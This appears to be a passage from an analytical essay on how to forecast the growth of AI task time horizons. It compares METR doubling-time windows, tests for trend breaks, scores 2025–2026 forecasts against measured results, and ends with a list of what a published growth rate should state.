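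There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to AI. Farmer and Lafond selected technologies whose costs fell over their whole record, so those that stopped improving were more likely to be left out, which favours long windows. AI time horizons also grow faster than anything in the collection. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with the logarithm of its cost falling by 0.84 a year, while METR's trend since 2019 corresponds to a rise of 1.29 a year in the logarithm of the time horizon.

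### When a trend break justifies a shorter window

The same model shows how large a break must be before a shorter window gives a better estimate of the current rate. Suppose that the record covers m years and that the rate changed by Δ a years ago. The long window is wrong by Δ(m − a)/m on average, with a variance of K²/m. A window that starts at the break has no such bias, but its variance is K²/a. Adding the squared bias to the variance for each window and comparing the totals, the short window is better if

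Δ² > K² · [1/a + 1/(m − a)]

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the two rates, measured separately before and after the break. Shortening the window therefore pays if the true change is larger than one standard error of the measured change. (If the noise comes from errors in the scores instead, the same rule holds when the two periods are equally long.)

On METR's current tasks, growth was 0.9 doublings per year faster in 2024–2025 than in 2022–2023, with a standard error of about 0.7, which slightly favours the shorter window. On the original tasks, growth slowed by 0.4 doublings per year, which doesn't favour it. The true changes may be larger or smaller than these measured ones. Epoch AI's capability index gives a stronger reason to shorten the window, because it shows stronger evidence of a break in 2024.

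Confirming a break in the trend takes time. Suppose a forecaster has five years of data from before the break and uses only the scores at the start and end of the periods before and after it. Suppose also that each score has an independent error of 0.54 doublings, the same as for Claude Opus 4.5. If growth then doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 doublings per year, the change would reach two standard errors after about eleven months. A 40% increase would take two years and nine months to reach that level. Errors that the models share would shorten both times, and random steps in progress would lengthen them.

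### How past forecasts turned out

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues had doubling times for three windows: 212 days for 2019–2025, 191 days for 2023–2025 without the shortest tasks, and 104 days for 2024 models. They preferred the longest window and had much less confidence in the 2024 trend because it was based on only six models.

The next table applies each rate to the newest model in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes. The last column covers the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or one work week.

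| Window | November 2025 | February 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 2.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5–7 hours |
| 2023–2025 | 2.7 hours | 3.5 hours | 6–8 hours |
| 2024 only | 6.2 hours | 10 hours | 27–49 hours |
| Measured | 5.3 hours (Opus 4.5) | 12 hours (Opus 4.6) | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |

The window that Kwa and colleagues trusted least gave the best forecast each time. But the three results should count as one success, because they all followed the same faster trend. Other forecasts of fast growth from that period were too high. Data from another programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, gave a doubling time of about 70 days, which would have implied a horizon of 15 hours by November 2025. Kwa and colleagues suspected that this rate was too fast, because annotators had underestimated how long the easier tasks take. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable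 arguments for a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

The long-run trend was also more accurate at first than the table suggests. According to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, the models from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were only one to three months ahead of METR's seven-month curve. The large errors came with the next two Claude models.

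Kwa and colleagues also forecast when the horizon would reach 167 hours. Their main forecast had an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031, while a forecast based on the recent trend put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028. From 40 hours, about two doublings remain. Even at 212 days each, these would be complete by the end of 2027. For the main forecast to be right, the doubling time would have to lengthen to about a year. The forecast based on the recent trend now looks better, though the outcome is still open.

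Forecasts from early 2026 are harder to score. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is at the edge of the January range and closer to the January median than to 100 hours, so Cotra may have put too much weight on one noisy result when revising the forecast. Newer models could still reach 100 hours.

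Another forecast from early 2026 was that growth would slow and return to seven-month doublings during 2026 or 2027. The reasoning was that reinforcement learning would soon take up a large share of computing budgets and could then grow only as fast as those budgets. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November, with no sign of a slowdown. But a growth rate fitted over several years could hide a recent slowdown. If the horizon doubled every 3.5 months for two and a half years and then every seven months for five months, the average doubling time would rise only to 3.8 months.

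### Where measurement ran out

METR's old tasks could not settle the question, because only five of the 228 take a person 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder reports. METR had also not published horizons for several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's doubling time since 2023 at 129 days as of October 2026, almost the same as the 131 days in January. The estimate barely changed partly because the newest models are missing.

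The November update by Kinniment and colleagues raised the ceiling. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, so the 40-hour figure may not be comparable with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's January revision, which changed both the tasks and the testing software, raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Since the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, the rise to 40 hours could represent nearly three doublings or none.

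A good forecast of the time horizon may also be of little help in predicting how well AI does other work. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Naam finds that horizons estimated from benchmarks at an 80% success rate are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's.

### An older model based on records

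Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, forecast the next record instead of growth per year. They began with speedrunning, in which people try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because it has many records. Their data cover 1,731 records in 25 categories. Improvements shrank in a regular way as the number of earlier records grew. A model fitted to the first ten records in each category predicted later ones better than a model that assumed no improvement.

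Erdil and Sevilla then applied a similar model to AI benchmarks, using results up to November 2021. On a log-odds scale, the typical improvement was proportional to n^−0.573, where n is the number of improvements so far. The tenth improvement was therefore typically about 27% as large as the first. They concluded that the benchmarks were far from saturated and that sudden large improvements were unlikely but possible.

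The model gives no dated forecast of AI capabilities, but its main pattern appears in later data. On Epoch AI's capability index, three records in 2022 and 2023 added 16.8 points, an average of 5.6 each, and twelve in 2024 and 2025 added 28.2, an average of 2.4 each. The average record was less than half as large in the second period, but progress per year sped up because records came four times as often. A forecaster who correctly predicted smaller improvements could still have missed the acceleration. Erdil and Sevilla acknowledge that they have less to say about the timing of records than about their size.

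### Combining windows and checking for breaks

When a break in the trend is plausible but unproven, averaging the rates from several windows limits the error from choosing the wrong one. Suppose two equally long periods have equally noisy, independent measured rates, and the true change between them equals the standard error of their measured difference. A long window that weights both periods equally and a short window that ignores the older one then have the same expected squared error in estimating the recent rate. Averaging the two windows gives the older period a quarter of the weight and reduces that error by 25%.

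The average of METR's three rates is 2.9 doublings per year, a doubling time of 125 days. Starting from Opus 4.5, growth at this rate would reach 40 hours after one year. That matches the figure for GPT-6 Astra, but the match is partly luck because GPT-6 came out at least two months before the year was up. The average also gives recent data extra weight because the three windows are nested. If each rate were calculated only from the endpoints of its window, growth since May 2024 would have about 60% of the weight, even though less than a quarter of the full period falls after that date.

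A forecaster can also choose such weights directly. If each year counts half as much as the year after it, the average is about as noisy as that of a three-year window. Two years after a break, a quarter of the weight is still on the old rate, compared with a third in an ordinary three-year window. Erdil and Sevilla tried weights of this kind on speedrunning records. Even with the best decay rate chosen in hindsight, the average error was 0.68%, compared with 0.77% for assuming no improvement and 0.59% for their own model. When measured by squared error, however, their model's advantage over the weighted average was not statistically significant.

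A forecaster who wants to drop the older data should first test for a break in the trend. A fair test is to hold back the later results and check whether the shorter window predicts them better, as Epoch AI did when comparing growth curves. Choosing the start date that gives the most striking contrast would bias the test toward finding a break. There is little evidence on how often breaks occur. Only a few of Erdil and Sevilla's 25 long series had a visible break, and none clearly had two, which was too few to test any model of breaks.

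### Tying the rate to its causes

No window of past data can show whether the causes of growth will continue. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train leading language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025, which is at least 13.3 doublings. The time horizon doubled about 10.5 times over roughly the same period, or at most 0.8 times per doubling of compute. If that ratio held, and compute went from doubling every six months to doubling every year, the horizon would go from doubling about 1.6 times a year to 0.8 times. But the ratio only compares two rising trends, and better algorithms also contributed to the growth in horizons.

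An input can also grow quickly for a while and then reach a limit. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and its share triples every six months. After two years the share is 81%, and it cannot triple again. A forecast based on those two years could be wrong even if the growth rate was measured perfectly.

Kwa and colleagues suggested in 2025 that training models to act as agents might have given a one-time boost, but they thought it more likely that such training would raise the growth rate above its 2019–2024 level. They also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up progress further. Horizons have now reached that level, so even a correct estimate of the rate since 2024 could be too low for the next few years.

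For forecasts of AI time horizons about a year ahead, METR's rate since 2023 is a reasonable starting point. That period includes both slower and faster growth, and its rate is close to the average of the three. The rates since 2019 and 2024 can serve as the slow and fast cases. For forecasts several years ahead, assumptions about computing power and automated research matter more than the choice of window.

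### What a published growth rate should state

Readers can judge a growth rate much better if its publisher gives five details:

- **The start of the window**, as an exact date and the model or value at that date. "Since 2024" can mean January or the first record of the year, which was in May on METR's original tasks.
- **The end of the window**, including whether it ends with a new record and whether the date is that of a release or an internal test.
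- **The number of data points** and the rule for including them. Records tend to cluster, so ten records from one burst of progress are weaker evidence than ten spread over several years.
- **How the publisher chose the window**, and whether that choice came before or after seeing the results.
- **The rate under other windows**, with the same data and method and an uncertainty interval for each. METR did much of this in January 2026, when it published rates from 2019, 2023 and 2024 on two sets of tasks, but gave no intervals for the rates from 2024.
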